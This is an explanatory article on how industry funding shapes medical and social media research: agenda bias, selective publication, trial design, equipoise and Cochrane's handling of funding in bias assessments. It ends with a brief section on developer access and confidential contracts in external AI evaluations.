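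In *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?*, Gøtzsche argues that journals and universities should treat ghostwriting as scientific misconduct, partly because respected names lend papers unearned credibility. Naming everyone involved would remove that false credibility, but it would not give the outside authors access to the data or the power to publish a result the company dislikes. They can secure those rights only in the agreement they sign before the trial begins.

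## How funding shapes which questions are studied

A company can influence research before anyone writes a protocol, by choosing which questions to fund. If companies fund some questions heavily and neglect others, the literature as a whole can be misleading even when every study is accurate. This skew in the choice of questions, rather than in how researchers answer them, is called research agenda bias.

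### How accurate studies can mislead together

Suppose sugary drinks and lack of exercise contribute equally to obesity, and public funders pay for 20 studies of each, all the same size. A drinks company then pays for 60 more studies of exercise. All 100 studies are accurate, but readers find four studies of exercise for every study of drinks, and may conclude that exercise matters more. The pooled estimate for exercise is also about twice as precise, so the effect of exercise may reach statistical significance when the equally large effect of drinks does not.

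The funding comparisons in earlier sections would miss this skew, because they test whether company-funded and other studies answer the same question differently. Here the two groups of exercise studies agree, so the risk ratio is 1, and there are no company-funded studies of drinks to compare. To detect the skew, a reviewer has to count how many studies address each question. That requires a judgment about how much research each question deserves, which is harder to defend than a judgment about whether a trial favored a drug.

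*Industrial Distraction* (Freeborn and O'Connor, 2024) uses causal models to argue that accurate, often high-quality research can mislead even a perfectly rational reader. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes an early example from the cigarette industry. The industry's research body supported Wilhelm Hueper, a scientist at the US National Cancer Institute who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His finding was correct, but it helped the cigarette companies because it drew attention to a cause other than smoking.

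### What companies choose to fund

The broadest survey of the evidence is a 2018 scoping review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues. (A scoping review maps the research on a topic without pooling it into one estimate.) They searched three databases up to September 2017 and found 36 articles on how industry funding affects research agendas. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarizes the results:

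| Type of study | Number | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of research topics by sponsor | 19 | Companies favor products and activities that someone can sell |
| Analyses of internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries | 7 | Companies promoted questions that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits |
| Surveys and interviews with researchers | 10 | Researchers with industry money tended to move toward applied, commercial work |

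In medicine, companies mostly fund research on drugs and devices that could earn a lot of money. Food companies tend to fund research on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, rather than on whole diets.

The first pattern is unsurprising and may be harmless if someone else funds the other questions. The documents are better evidence of intent, but they come from a few industries, some of which had been through major lawsuits. The surveys are the weakest evidence, because researchers who accepted industry money tended to view industry's role more favorably than those who didn't.

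According to *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, some analysts found that work with companies had biased university research toward private needs, while others argued that commercialization had not changed it significantly. Both sides relied on surveys, interviews and case studies, which may miss outside influences on the choice of topic if researchers don't notice them.

*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a separate study by Fabbri and colleagues of projects sponsored by food companies. Of these projects, 40% concerned physical activity and 10% concerned highly processed foods. This fits the accusation that Coca-Cola used exercise research to draw attention away from sugary drinks. But only Coca-Cola and a cocoa research center run by Mars disclosed enough detail to analyze, so the percentages can't describe the food industry in general.

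### The sugar industry and the tooth decay program

A company or trade group can also influence which research questions a government funds. In 1966 the US National Institute of Dental Research began planning a program to eradicate tooth decay within a decade. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) reconstructs the sugar industry's part in it, mainly from 319 documents that belonged to a chemist who had advised the industry's research foundation.

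The foundation did not deny that sugar damages teeth. In its 1950 annual report, it said it aimed to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". From 1967 to 1970 it helped fund work on a vaccine against decay and on an enzyme to break up dental plaque, either of which would have let people keep eating sugar. Makers of chocolate and sweets paid most of the cost.

In October 1969 the foundation assembled a panel to discuss research priorities. The panel included eight of the nine members of the institute's steering committee. The ninth, Robert Fitzgerald, had identified sucrose (table sugar) as the worst sugar for one type of cavity. Later that year the foundation sent the institute a report on dental research.

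The institute's 1971 invitation for research proposals incorporated 78% of the foundation's report. The institute copied or closely paraphrased 110 of the invitation's 274 lines on research priorities (40%) from that report.

The invitation did not ask for a standard test to rank foods by how much decay they cause, although scientists at the institute's own workshop in March 1970 had agreed they needed a quick one. The institute did not begin developing such a test until 1977. The next year, the Federal Trade Commission proposed limits on advertising decay-causing foods to children. Lobbying was a major reason the proposal failed, but the lack of a standard test also contributed.

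The copied text shows the industry had remarkable access, but it is weaker evidence that the industry changed the program. In September 1969, before the panel met, the institute's scientific director had already told the foundation that eliminating sugar was not practical as a public health measure. The steering committee discussed most of the eventual priorities in October, before the foundation sent its report. Since most of the committee had sat on the industry's panel, the report may partly have repeated the members' own ideas. Kearns and colleagues had internal documents from only one trade group and could not interview the people involved.

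Some of the research was useful. Fluoride treatments and protective sealants worked, but the enzyme failed in human trials. By 1980 the amount of tooth decay in children had fallen by more than 30%, although 64% of children still had some. Comparing industry-funded and public studies of fluoride might reveal nothing wrong with either, because the missing research was on food.

Tobacco companies gained similar access at the National Cancer Institute. They joined its working group on less hazardous cigarettes and used their seats to oppose funding for projects that threatened sales, such as programs to help people quit.

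### Industry ties and topics in social media research

Social media companies can influence what researchers study through access as well as money, since only they can run experiments across a whole platform. Outside testers of AI models depend on developers in a similar way. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them, or collaborated with their employees. It counted only ties within the three to five years for which the journals' rules required disclosure.

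By this definition, 49% of the articles had industry ties (interval 43% to 55%), but only 20% revealed a tie anywhere in the text. The 49% could overstate industry funding, because collaboration, the most common kind of tie, counted even if no money changed hands. It could also understate it, because public records miss a lot of funding. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

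The team then sorted the articles into five topics by the references they shared. Ties were about as common as expected in research on mental health, political behavior and social networks. They were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, and scarce in research on platform dynamics, such as how the structure of a network affects what spreads. Research on platform dynamics is more likely to reveal harms that come from the platforms themselves, while research on sharing misinformation concerns users' choices.

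Articles on sharing misinformation were also nearly twice as common as articles on platform dynamics, but received about half as many citations each. Company money may have helped produce the extra articles, but we can't tell from the data. Companies may have changed what researchers studied, or supported people who already had suitable interests. The two topics may also attract people from different disciplines, some of which work with companies more often than others. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not test whether researchers with company ties reported different findings from those without ties on the same topic.

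Ten percent of the authors accounted for 79% of company support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. A company that supports only a few researchers has a lot of freedom to choose those whose work suits it.

### Funding researchers whose methods already suit the company

That choice can bias a field even if the funding never changes anyone's mind. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the 1970s many cardiologists thought that suppressing these heartbeats would prevent heart attacks, but they disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether a drug suppressed the irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks.

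Drug companies funded the second group and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the FDA should evaluate the drugs. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies canceled their contracts. Morganroth's views on method were much the same before and after he received industry money. Researchers without company funding also came to use the quicker measure.

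In 1989 a large randomized trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of people.

Company money may not have been the main reason the quicker measure spread, because a test that takes weeks instead of years appeals to any researcher. Holman and Bruner therefore built a computer model in which money could not affect anyone's judgment. It works as follows:

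1. Twenty researchers compare a drug that succeeds 45% of the time with no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time. They don't know these rates.
2. Each researcher has a slightly different method, and so sees slightly different success rates. For example, someone who counts suppressed heartbeats as successes will see better results from the drug than someone who counts survivors.
3. In each round, researchers test the option they think is better. They share the results with their contacts, and everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.
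4. The company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug appear to succeed more often than a set threshold, such as 48% of the time.
5. Occasionally a researcher leaves and a newcomer copies the method of someone in the field. Researchers who run more trials are more likely to be copied.

Suppose that each of the 20 researchers runs 75 trials a round and that five of them use methods the company likes. A newcomer has a 25% chance of copying one of those five. If the company pays for each of the five to run 100 extra trials, the chance rises to 44%, because the five now run 875 of the field's 2,000 trials. Each newcomer who copies one of them then qualifies for company money too.

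In the simulations, even modest funding made the researchers significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and larger amounts made them less likely still. The company had no effect if all the researchers used the same method, because it then couldn't choose whom to fund based on method.

Holman and Bruner also added to their model a public funder that supported anyone who ran more than 75 trials a round. This funding helped only when the funder ignored company-funded trials. When the funder counted them, it made matters worse. A researcher who ran 60 trials independently could then qualify by running another 20 with company money.

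Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that a real company can't know in advance how often each researcher's method will succeed. In their model, the company has to learn which researchers to fund from their results. The company could still disrupt researchers' agreement on the truth, and did so more easily when their methods varied more. The objection is also weaker for the heart drugs, because companies could read in published papers how each group measured success.

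Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto found that a second funder who chose researchers at random partly counteracted the company's influence. They suggest exploring funding lotteries, which usually draw only from proposals that have passed a quality check. They also doubt that a public funder could follow Holman and Bruner's advice to ignore company-funded work, because so many researchers don't disclose company funding. The social media study supports that doubt.

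Neither model lets researchers discover that their method is wrong, so both probably exaggerate how long an error would last. In reality, Winkle changed methods, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

Someone could test this explanation by recording researchers' methods before and after their first company grant. If companies mainly select researchers who already use methods they favor, those researchers' methods should differ from their peers' before the grant and change little afterward. A difference that first appears after the grant would suggest that the money changed their methods. If selection is the explanation, company-favored methods should also spread fastest through the students of well-funded researchers.

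### Sharing only the studies that suit the company

A company can also bias what people believe by choosing which existing studies to publicize, without funding any research. In 1954 the tobacco industry sent a pamphlet that emphasized favorable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. Weatherall and colleagues modeled this strategy.

In one version of their model, an established treatment succeeds 50% of the time and a new one 55%, but people know only that the new one's rate is either 55% or 45%. Scientists test the new treatment honestly and share their results with one another. Policymakers start out skeptical of it and hear from some of the scientists. A company that wants them to keep the old treatment fabricates nothing, but sends them every study in which the new one succeeded less than half the time.

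The company's supply depends on how often a good treatment looks bad by chance. If a study has *n* patients, the chance of exactly *i* successes is C(*n*, *i*) × 0.55^*i* × 0.45^(*n* − *i*), where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* patients out of *n*. For a study with 10 patients, the chance of fewer than five successes is the sum for zero to four:

0.0003 + 0.0042 + 0.0229 + 0.0746 + 0.1596 = 0.2616, or about 26%.

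A study with 100 patients has about a 13% chance of fewer than 50 successes. The table shows the results that would be available to the company if scientists divided 1,000 patients into studies of different sizes.

| Patients per study | Number of studies | Chance that under half succeed | Studies the company can use | Average success rate in those studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 45% | 450 | 0% |
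| 10 | 100 | 26% | 26 | 35% |
| 100 | 10 | 13% | About 1 | 47% |

Small studies give the company more results to choose from, and the ones it chooses look worse. If all 1,000 patients were in a single study, the chance of it showing a success rate below half would be less than 1 in 1,000.

Whether the company wins depends on how many scientists each policymaker hears from. Because the new treatment's success rate is either 55% or 45%, one success is as much evidence for the treatment as one failure is against it, so only the difference between the number of successes and failures matters. Suppose 20 scientists each treat 10 patients in a round. On average, each scientist reports one more success than failure (5.5 against 4.5). The company finds about five unfavorable studies, which together have about 16 more failures than successes.

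A policymaker who hears from 10 scientists therefore sees a surplus of 10 successes from the scientists and a surplus of 16 failures from the company, and will gradually become convinced that the new treatment is worse. To learn the truth, the policymaker would have to hear from at least 16 of the 20 scientists, partly because the same study can arrive twice, once from its author and once from the company. If policymakers ignored duplicates, hearing from nine scientists would be enough. If each study had 100 patients, hearing from two would be enough even with duplicates.

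Weatherall and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where scientists often reached the right conclusion while policymakers became nearly certain of the wrong one. Longer scientific debates made this worse when the company was winning, because they gave it more time to find and share misleading results.

In a second version, the company runs its own honest studies and publishes only the unfavorable ones, much as drug companies left failed trials unpublished. Its best strategy is to make each study as small as possible. If it ran 50 single-patient studies, it could report about 22 failures and no successes. That would outweigh the results of ten scientists who tested 100 patients in total and found, on average, 10 more successes than failures.

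Real readers would take single-patient studies less seriously than the model's policymakers do. These policymakers also never suspect that the company is selecting studies, and they trust it as much as they trust the scientists. A systematic review that found every study would defeat the company's strategy, as long as scientists had published them all. The model fits a busy doctor or legislator better than a drug regulator with access to complete trial data.

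Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model can't prove the tobacco industry's campaign worked this way. Researchers could test the model by comparing the studies a company sends to doctors with all the studies on the same question. If the model is right, the company's selection should contain a higher proportion of small studies with unusual results, and doctors who rely on it should hold less accurate beliefs. The effect should be largest where treatments differ only slightly and most studies are small.

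The two strategies can reinforce each other, because researchers with company funding produce more studies for the company to share. *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning* (Schöppl, 2025) modeled two similar kinds of influence: steering scientists toward uninformative experiments and hiding unwelcome results. It concluded that both plausibly threaten scientific debate, even under highly optimistic assumptions.

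### Research that nobody else would fund

Companies also pay for useful work that might not happen otherwise. They provide most of the money for drug trials in the United States, and public funders would struggle to replace it. Some experiments on social media would be impossible without the platforms. Even research that a company funds for selfish reasons can be valuable, as Hueper's work on asbestos was.

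*The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a guide for people who write evidence reviews, accepts that some industry-funded reviews address legitimate and useful questions. But it points out that drug companies pay for research on medical treatments rather than prevention, which would compete with their products.

The disagreement is partly about whether company money adds to other research or displaces it. In the obesity example, the 60 extra studies of exercise did not displace the 20 studies of drinks, and a reader who knows about the imbalance is better off with all 100. The harm is greater if company grants draw researchers away from studying drinks, or if public funders copy the company's priorities. The surveys in the Fabbri review suggest that company grants do redirect researchers to some extent. The tooth decay program may be an example of a public funder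 copying industry priorities, although the institute might have chosen the same ones without the industry.

Lisa Bero, a coauthor of the Fabbri review, wants more independent funding and disclosure of a sponsor's role in choosing the question, according to the University of Sydney. Disclosure can't reveal studies that nobody carried out, so independent funding seems more useful. But if Holman and Bruner are right, independent funding could make the skew worse when funders reward researchers for output that company money made possible.

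## Bias, or sponsors testing likely winners?

Company-funded trials might succeed more often because companies test better products. Late-stage trials are expensive, so a company has little reason to pay for one unless it expects the drug to succeed. By then it has usually run smaller trials and dropped the candidates that did badly. Public funders more often compare treatments that doctors already use, where nobody knows which is better. *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, a review of trials funded by a British government program, mentions companies' heavy investment in drug development as a reason their trials may succeed more often than public ones.

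### A funding effect without bias

Suppose that 70% of the drugs in company-funded trials work, compared with 50% of those in independent trials. Every trial has an 80% chance of a positive result if the drug works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The shares of positive trials are then:

- **Company-funded:** 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 57.5%
- **Independent:** 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 42.5%

The risk ratio is 1.35, a little above the Cochrane estimate of 1.27 for favorable efficacy results, even though no company in the example influenced a result. If 65% of the companies' drugs worked instead of 70%, the ratio would be almost exactly 1.27.

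In this example, doctors should trust a positive company-funded trial slightly more than a positive independent one, because the drug works in 97% of the positive company-funded trials (0.56 out of 0.575) and 94% of the positive independent ones (0.40 out of 0.425).

But other causes, including bias, can produce similar ratios. In the second and third rows below, half of the drugs in each group work.

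| How company-funded trials differ | Positive, company-funded | Positive, independent | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the drugs work (70% against 50%) | 57.5% | 42.5% | 1.35 |
| The trials are larger and detect 90% of working drugs | 47.5% | 42.5% | 1.12 |
| Companies leave half of their negative trials unpublished | 59.6% | 42.5% | 1.40 |

A reviewer who sees only the published trials can't tell the first row from the third. Real data have the same ambiguity. *Randomised trials in context* (Pearce, Raman and Turner, 2015) describes a study by Bourgeois and colleagues of 546 registered trials of five drug classes. Among trials with a nonprofit sponsor, 85% of those with company contributions had favorable outcomes, compared with 62% of those without. The companies may have influenced the trials they contributed to, or chosen to support ones that looked promising.

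Very high success rates are harder to explain by sponsors' choice of drugs alone. If trials detect 80% of working drugs, no more than 80% of trials can be positive, even if every drug works. Flacco and colleagues found favorable results in 82% of industry-funded head-to-head trials. Even if those trials could detect 90% of working drugs, about 91% of the drugs would have to work to produce that rate. The 82% figure is partly due to a generous definition of "favorable" and to non-inferiority trials.

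### Findings that better drugs can't explain

Choosing good drugs should improve a company's results, but it doesn't explain conclusions that go beyond those results. In the blood pressure meta-analyses that Yank and colleagues studied, ties to a drug company predicted favorable conclusions but not favorable results. Choosing good drugs also can't explain why, when rival companies tested the same two antipsychotics, each company's own drug won, since the two drugs can't each be better than the other.

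A trial can also be a likely winner because of its design. A company that tests its drug against too low a dose of a rival's can predict the result as confidently as a company with an excellent drug. Evidence that companies are good at predicting success therefore doesn't show whether they are judging the drug or relying on the design.

*Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics* reports that the newer antipsychotics with the largest measured advantages over older drugs also had the most studies. Companies may have invested most in their best drugs, or a large number of sponsored studies may have made some drugs look better than they were.

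### The same drugs under different sponsors

Researchers can separate these explanations by comparing trials of the same drugs under different sponsors. If the makers of drugs A and B each pay for a trial of A against B, the true difference between the drugs is the same in both trials, however carefully each company chose what to develop. Oostrom used this approach in 2024 and found that psychiatric drugs looked more effective when their makers sponsored the trial. *Counting Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that the data came from roughly 600 trials in a meta-analysis spanning five decades.

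Unpublished trials could explain that gap, although better drugs can't. Suppose drugs A and B are equally good, and each drug's maker runs ten trials comparing them. By chance, about five in each set will favor A and five will favor B. If each company publishes only the trials that favor its own drug, every published trial will favor its sponsor, even though all 20 were fair. Oostrom found publication bias in the psychiatric trials. *Counting Clinical Trials* reports that this bias persisted across the years but had stopped changing much by the early 2000s.

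The comparison also can't rule out that sponsors choose to test their drugs in the patients they expect to benefit most. The maker of A, for example, may know that its drug does best in severely ill patients and test it in them. The result would be correct for those patients but misleading for others.

Not all studies of psychiatric drugs find a sponsor advantage. *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs* found that the sponsor's drug had no average advantage on overall symptoms in blinded trials. The standardized difference was 0.00 (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.04), so any average advantage in those trials must be very small. The estimate for unblinded trials was too imprecise to be informative (0.27, interval −0.08 to 0.62). The result for blinded trials fits the consistent ranking of drugs that Leucht and colleagues found. Much of the contradiction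 between sponsors' antipsychotic trials may therefore come from side effects, secondary outcomes and the wording of abstracts.

### How much selection between trial phases explains

Companies usually test a drug in a small phase II trial before they pay for a larger phase III trial. If they continue only with drugs that did well in phase II, more of their phase III trials should succeed. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2019) measured how much of phase III success this selection explains. It used 12,621 p-values for primary outcomes from 4,977 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, excluding non-inferiority trials.

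| Lead sponsor | Significant results in phase II | Significant results in phase III |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 45.7% | 70.6% |
| Government, university or other | 34.7% | 34.8% |

The team read the protocols of the phase II trials and searched the registry for later phase III trials of the same drug for the same condition. They used these matches to estimate how a drug's chance of continuing to phase III depended on its phase II result. They then predicted the phase III results by giving more weight to phase II results that were more likely to lead to a phase III trial.

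For example, suppose that 46 of 100 phase II results are significant. If companies continue after 40% of the significant results and 20% of the others, about 29 results will lead to a phase III trial, and about 18 of those will be significant. Selection alone would then raise the share of significant results from 46% to 63%.

The prediction worked well for the ten largest companies but poorly for smaller ones:

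| Share of significant results | Ten largest companies | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rise from phase II to phase III | 21.9 points | 25.8 points |
| Explained by selection | 18.5 points (85%) | 7.4 points (29%) |
| Unexplained | 3.4 points | 18.4 points |

The unexplained part for the largest companies was small enough to be due to chance. The contrast also held when Adda and colleagues defined "large" in 56 different ways, with selection explaining 57% to 101% of the rise for large companies and 19% to 44% for small ones.

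Smaller companies were more willing to continue after a weak phase II result, perhaps because they had fewer other drugs to develop. Their phase III results should therefore have been weaker, but they were much better than predicted. The number of these results also jumped right at the threshold for statistical significance, which suggests that some companies did not report results that fell short. Secondary outcomes, which matter less for approval, showed no such jump. Small companies may have more to gain from a misleading result and less reputation to lose, but the study did not test this explanation.

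Adda and colleagues found no pile-up of results just above the significance threshold, which would have suggested that researchers were adjusting analyses until their results were barely significant. The team excluded one company, Colgate-Palmolive, because it had reported 137 of its 150 p-values as exactly 0.05, apparently by mistake, which could have created a false pile-up.

The method assumes that a drug's phase III result will, on average, be as strong as its phase II result. This assumption could be wrong in either direction. Some drugs do well in phase II by luck and then do worse in phase III, so selection may explain less than the estimates suggest. But phase III trials have more patients, so the same benefit produces a stronger statistical result, and selection may explain more than the estimates suggest.

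Selection between phases also explains only part of the gap between companies and other sponsors. That gap was 11 percentage points in phase II and about 36 in phase III. Across all companies, selection explained roughly 13 points of the increase and left about 12 unexplained. A weak comparator or a convenient outcome measure could raise success rates in both phases, and this method would not detect it.

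Companies also sometimes run phase III trials without a phase II trial first. *Association of Industry and Academic Sponsorship With Negative Phase 3 Oncology Trials* examined 67 phase III cancer trials with negative results, 42 of them industry-sponsored. For 28 of the 67, no phase II trial was available. Trials that skip phase II may fail more often, so a sample of failed trials probably overstates how common skipping it is.

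### One company's cancer trials

*Treatment Success in Cancer* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) compared GSK's 40 phase III cancer trials with 77 by a publicly funded Canadian group. It included unpublished trials from both, so it could rule out publication bias as the main explanation for a difference in results between industry-funded and publicly funded trials. GSK had agreed in 2004 to post the results of all its trials as part of settling a lawsuit by the State of New York. Some trials compared more than two treatments, so the percentages below refer to comparisons rather than trials.

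| Verdict on the new treatment | GSK | Canadian group |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better on the primary outcome | 42% | 25% |
| Better, according to the investigators | 80% | 44% |
| Fit to become standard care, according to the investigators | 32% | 10% |

Much of the gap seems to come from what each group tested. Drugs against nausea and vomiting made up 74% of GSK's comparisons but only 17% of the Canadian group's. For those drugs, the two groups found nearly the same benefit, with odds ratios of 0.52 and 0.55 (below 1 favors the new treatment). The odds ratio for overall survival was 0.91 in both. These subgroups were small, so a real difference between the two groups could have gone undetected.

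GSK's anti-nausea drug ondansetron accounted for several of its successes, which fits the likely-winners explanation. But a drug that works can still look better than it is. Pearce and colleagues describe a review of published trials of ondansetron for vomiting after surgery, in which 17% of the trials duplicated data from others. Counting the duplicates exaggerated the drug's benefit by 23%.

The choice of comparator is more troubling. All 11 of GSK's comparisons with placebo or no treatment gave significant results, but only 3 of the Canadian group's 10 did. Djulbegovic and colleagues ask whether GSK was really uncertain how those trials would turn out. The overall gap between the two groups disappeared in the last decade of the study, which ended in 2010. Highly effective new drugs may have become harder to find, or criticism may have led companies to design fairer trials.

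In both groups, investigators favored new treatments nearly twice as often as the primary outcomes did (1.9 times as often at GSK and about 1.8 in the Canadian group). Company funding therefore did little to widen the gap between results and conclusions here. This contrasts with the blood pressure meta-analyses, but reviewers have more freedom to interpret evidence than trial investigators do.

### The equipoise debate

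The likely-winners explanation defends companies against accusations of bias but raises an ethical problem. If a company expects its drug to win, the trial assigns some patients to a treatment that the company believes is worse. That conflicts with equipoise, the requirement that there be real uncertainty beforehand about which treatment is better.

In 2000, Djulbegovic and others reported on 136 trials of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The new treatment did better in 74% of trials with a for-profit sponsor and 53% of those with a nonprofit one, according to Pearce and colleagues. Djulbegovic argues that researchers in fair trials can't predict which treatment will do better, so new treatments should do better about as often as worse. Only the nonprofit figure fits that prediction.

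Patients might also refuse to take part if they knew the odds. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite research in which only 3% of people were willing to join a randomized trial if the new treatment had at least an 80% chance of being better.

Fries and Krishnan took the opposite view in 2004. They examined 45 abstracts of industry-sponsored trials from meetings of the American College of Rheumatology, and all 45 favored the sponsor's drug. They called this "design bias" and considered it necessary for efficient progress. They argued that companies should use early research to discard weak drugs, so that the drugs in large trials are likely to succeed.

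This is a good argument for screening drugs, but screening alone is unlikely to produce 45 wins out of 45. Even if every drug worked and each trial had a 95% chance of showing it, the chance of all 45 succeeding would be about 10%. With the more usual 80%, it would be less than 1 in 20,000. Weak comparators or selective presentation of results probably contributed, and neither helps doctors find better drugs. The calculation assumes that every favorable abstract reported a statistically significant success, but some may have met a looser standard.

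The debate also depends on whose uncertainty counts. Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, trace the dominant answer to the ethicist Benjamin Freedman, who argued in 1987 that a trial is ethical if the expert community is uncertain which treatment is better. A company can then be confident in its drug without violating equipoise, if outside experts have good reason to doubt it. This seems reasonable when the company is merely optimistic, but is harder to accept when it has unpublished data that would settle the question.

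Franklin Miller and Howard Brody reject the requirement itself, arguing that researchers don't owe trial participants the same duty of treatment that doctors owe their patients. Heynemann and colleagues would keep equipoise for conventional phase III trials, but they describe a paradox that the ethicists Spencer Hey and Jonathan Kimmelman identified. The better phase II trials become at predicting success, the less uncertain experts can be when phase III begins. The selection that Adda and colleagues measured is a reason to trust large companies' results, but if it worked perfectly, it would remove the usual ethical justification for the phase III trial.

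### Whether funding belongs in a risk-of-bias tool

Reviewers must decide how to treat a company-funded trial that has no visible flaws. If companies test better drugs, marking the trial down for its funding would penalize a good drug. If companies influence results in ways that reviewers can't see, ignoring the funding would leave the review biased. In 2013 Lisa Bero and the statistician Jonathan Sterne debated whether Cochrane should add funding to its tool for assessing risk of bias in trials.

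Bero wanted to include funding, arguing that it fits the definition of a source of bias and that there is good evidence of its effects. Companies can choose inferior comparators, code outcomes in a biased way, or report selectively, according to a passage from the exchange quoted in *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* (Lundh and Hróbjartsson, 2019). In her view, those who would leave funding out assume that reviewers can identify and measure all these mechanisms.

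Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, agreed that industry funding causes serious problems but thought that a funding item in the tool, which rates individual trials, was the wrong way to assess them. Skilled professionals usually run company trials, and there is little evidence that the trials' methods are worse. The main problems are missing trials, missing outcomes and poorly chosen comparators. If a company hides its negative trials of a flu drug, for example, the published trials may still be accurate, but a meta-analysis of them will be biased, so reviewers should assess the bias in the meta-analysis.

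Sterne's main example was VIGOR, a trial published in 2000 that compared Merck's rofecoxib with naproxen. Patients on rofecoxib had fewer ulcer complications but five times the risk of a heart attack (interval 1.7 to 14.5). The published article suggested that naproxen protects the heart, and Merck kept selling rofecoxib until 2004. Because the article included the heart attack results, rating the trial as biased could have led readers to dismiss the evidence of harm. Sterne recommended looking harder for unreported results, examining the comparator closely, and using network meta-analysis to compare all the available drugs.

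Sterne and Bero disagree more about what "bias" means than about what companies do. Lundh and Hróbjartsson distinguish three common meanings: an error in a trial's result, a broader problem with its methods or relevance, and a person's lack of neutrality. Sterne's position follows from the first meaning, and some of Bero's mechanisms are examples of the second.

Each proposal has a practical weakness. Sterne's proposal works only if reviewers can find the missing trials and recognize a bad comparator, and the antidepressant and gabapentin cases show how hard that can be without regulators' or companies' files. With a simple funding item, reviewers would give a careful company trial the same mark as a misleading one. They would also mark down most of the evidence, because industry funds about 69% of drug trials. Nejstgaard and colleagues found that benefits looked larger only when reviews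 classified trials by the funder's likely influence. This suggests a compromise in which reviewers rate the sponsor's role rather than its funding.

### How current tools handle funding

Cochrane did not add a funding item to its current tool, RoB 2, which has five domains: randomization, departures from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. According to *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)*, Cochrane also dropped the original tool's "other bias" category. Some reviewers had used that category to assess funding.

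Cochrane reviews were inconsistent in how they handled funding. In one sample, only 30% reported who had funded the trials. In another, about three in ten included funding or conflicts of interest in their risk-of-bias ratings. Lundh and Hróbjartsson contrast two reviews to show how much this can matter. One found no substantial differences by funding and, for several drugs, rated the evidence for most comparisons as moderate. The other rated all the industry trials as at high risk of bias and the evidence as very low in quality.

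Some reviewers now consider the funder's role. *Immunomodulators and immunosuppressants for progressive multiple sclerosis* rated an industry-funded trial as at high risk of bias if the funder helped to handle and interpret the data, helped to write the report, or approved the final paper. Reviewers can do this only if the paper describes the funder's role, as *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* asks authors to do.

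Researchers who assess chemicals have moved closer to Bero's position. In 2014, the US National Academies advised the Environmental Protection Agency to consider funding when judging the risk of bias in studies for its chemical assessments. *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions* recommends that agencies add a separate domain for funding and authors' conflicts of interest, without automatically excluding industry studies. *The risk of bias in observational studies of exposures (ROBINS-E) tool* criticizes a tool for assessing studies of environmental and other exposures because the tool omits funding and conflicts of interest.

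Cochrane chose to develop a separate tool, called TACIT, for trials. Reviewers answer a series of questions and decide whether there is "notable concern" about the funder, the main academic researchers and the trial as a whole. They also judge whether they had enough information to decide. *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, by Lundh, Boutron and colleagues, describes a consensus meeting on a near-final version in May 2025. Cochrane has since encouraged reviewers to use an unpublished version and planned to submit a paper on it in early 2026, according to its *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*.

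A result rated as being of notable concern may still be correct. Reviewers can use the rating to compare trials with and without notable concern, or to recalculate the overall result without the trials that raise it. If all the trials test the same treatment against the same comparator, and those of notable concern show a larger benefit, it would be hard to explain the difference by companies having picked better drugs.

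## What is known about developer influence on AI evaluations

AI companies test their own models and publish many of the results. External evaluators also test them. Some use only the public product, while others rely on access that the developer grants and can withdraw. No published study seems to have sorted these evaluations by funding or access and compared their findings, as the Cochrane review did for drug trials. The available evidence consists of individual cases, published contract terms and a few trials of AI products.

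Such a study would be hard to do because a reviewer couldn't reliably sort evaluations by their contract terms or count the unpublished ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the end of 2025, outside evaluators and developers almost always worked under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. It adds that developers' reports often left out the methods and sometimes the evaluator's name. Several of the authors work for evaluation organizations, so they know these contracts well but also stand to gain from more demand for audits.

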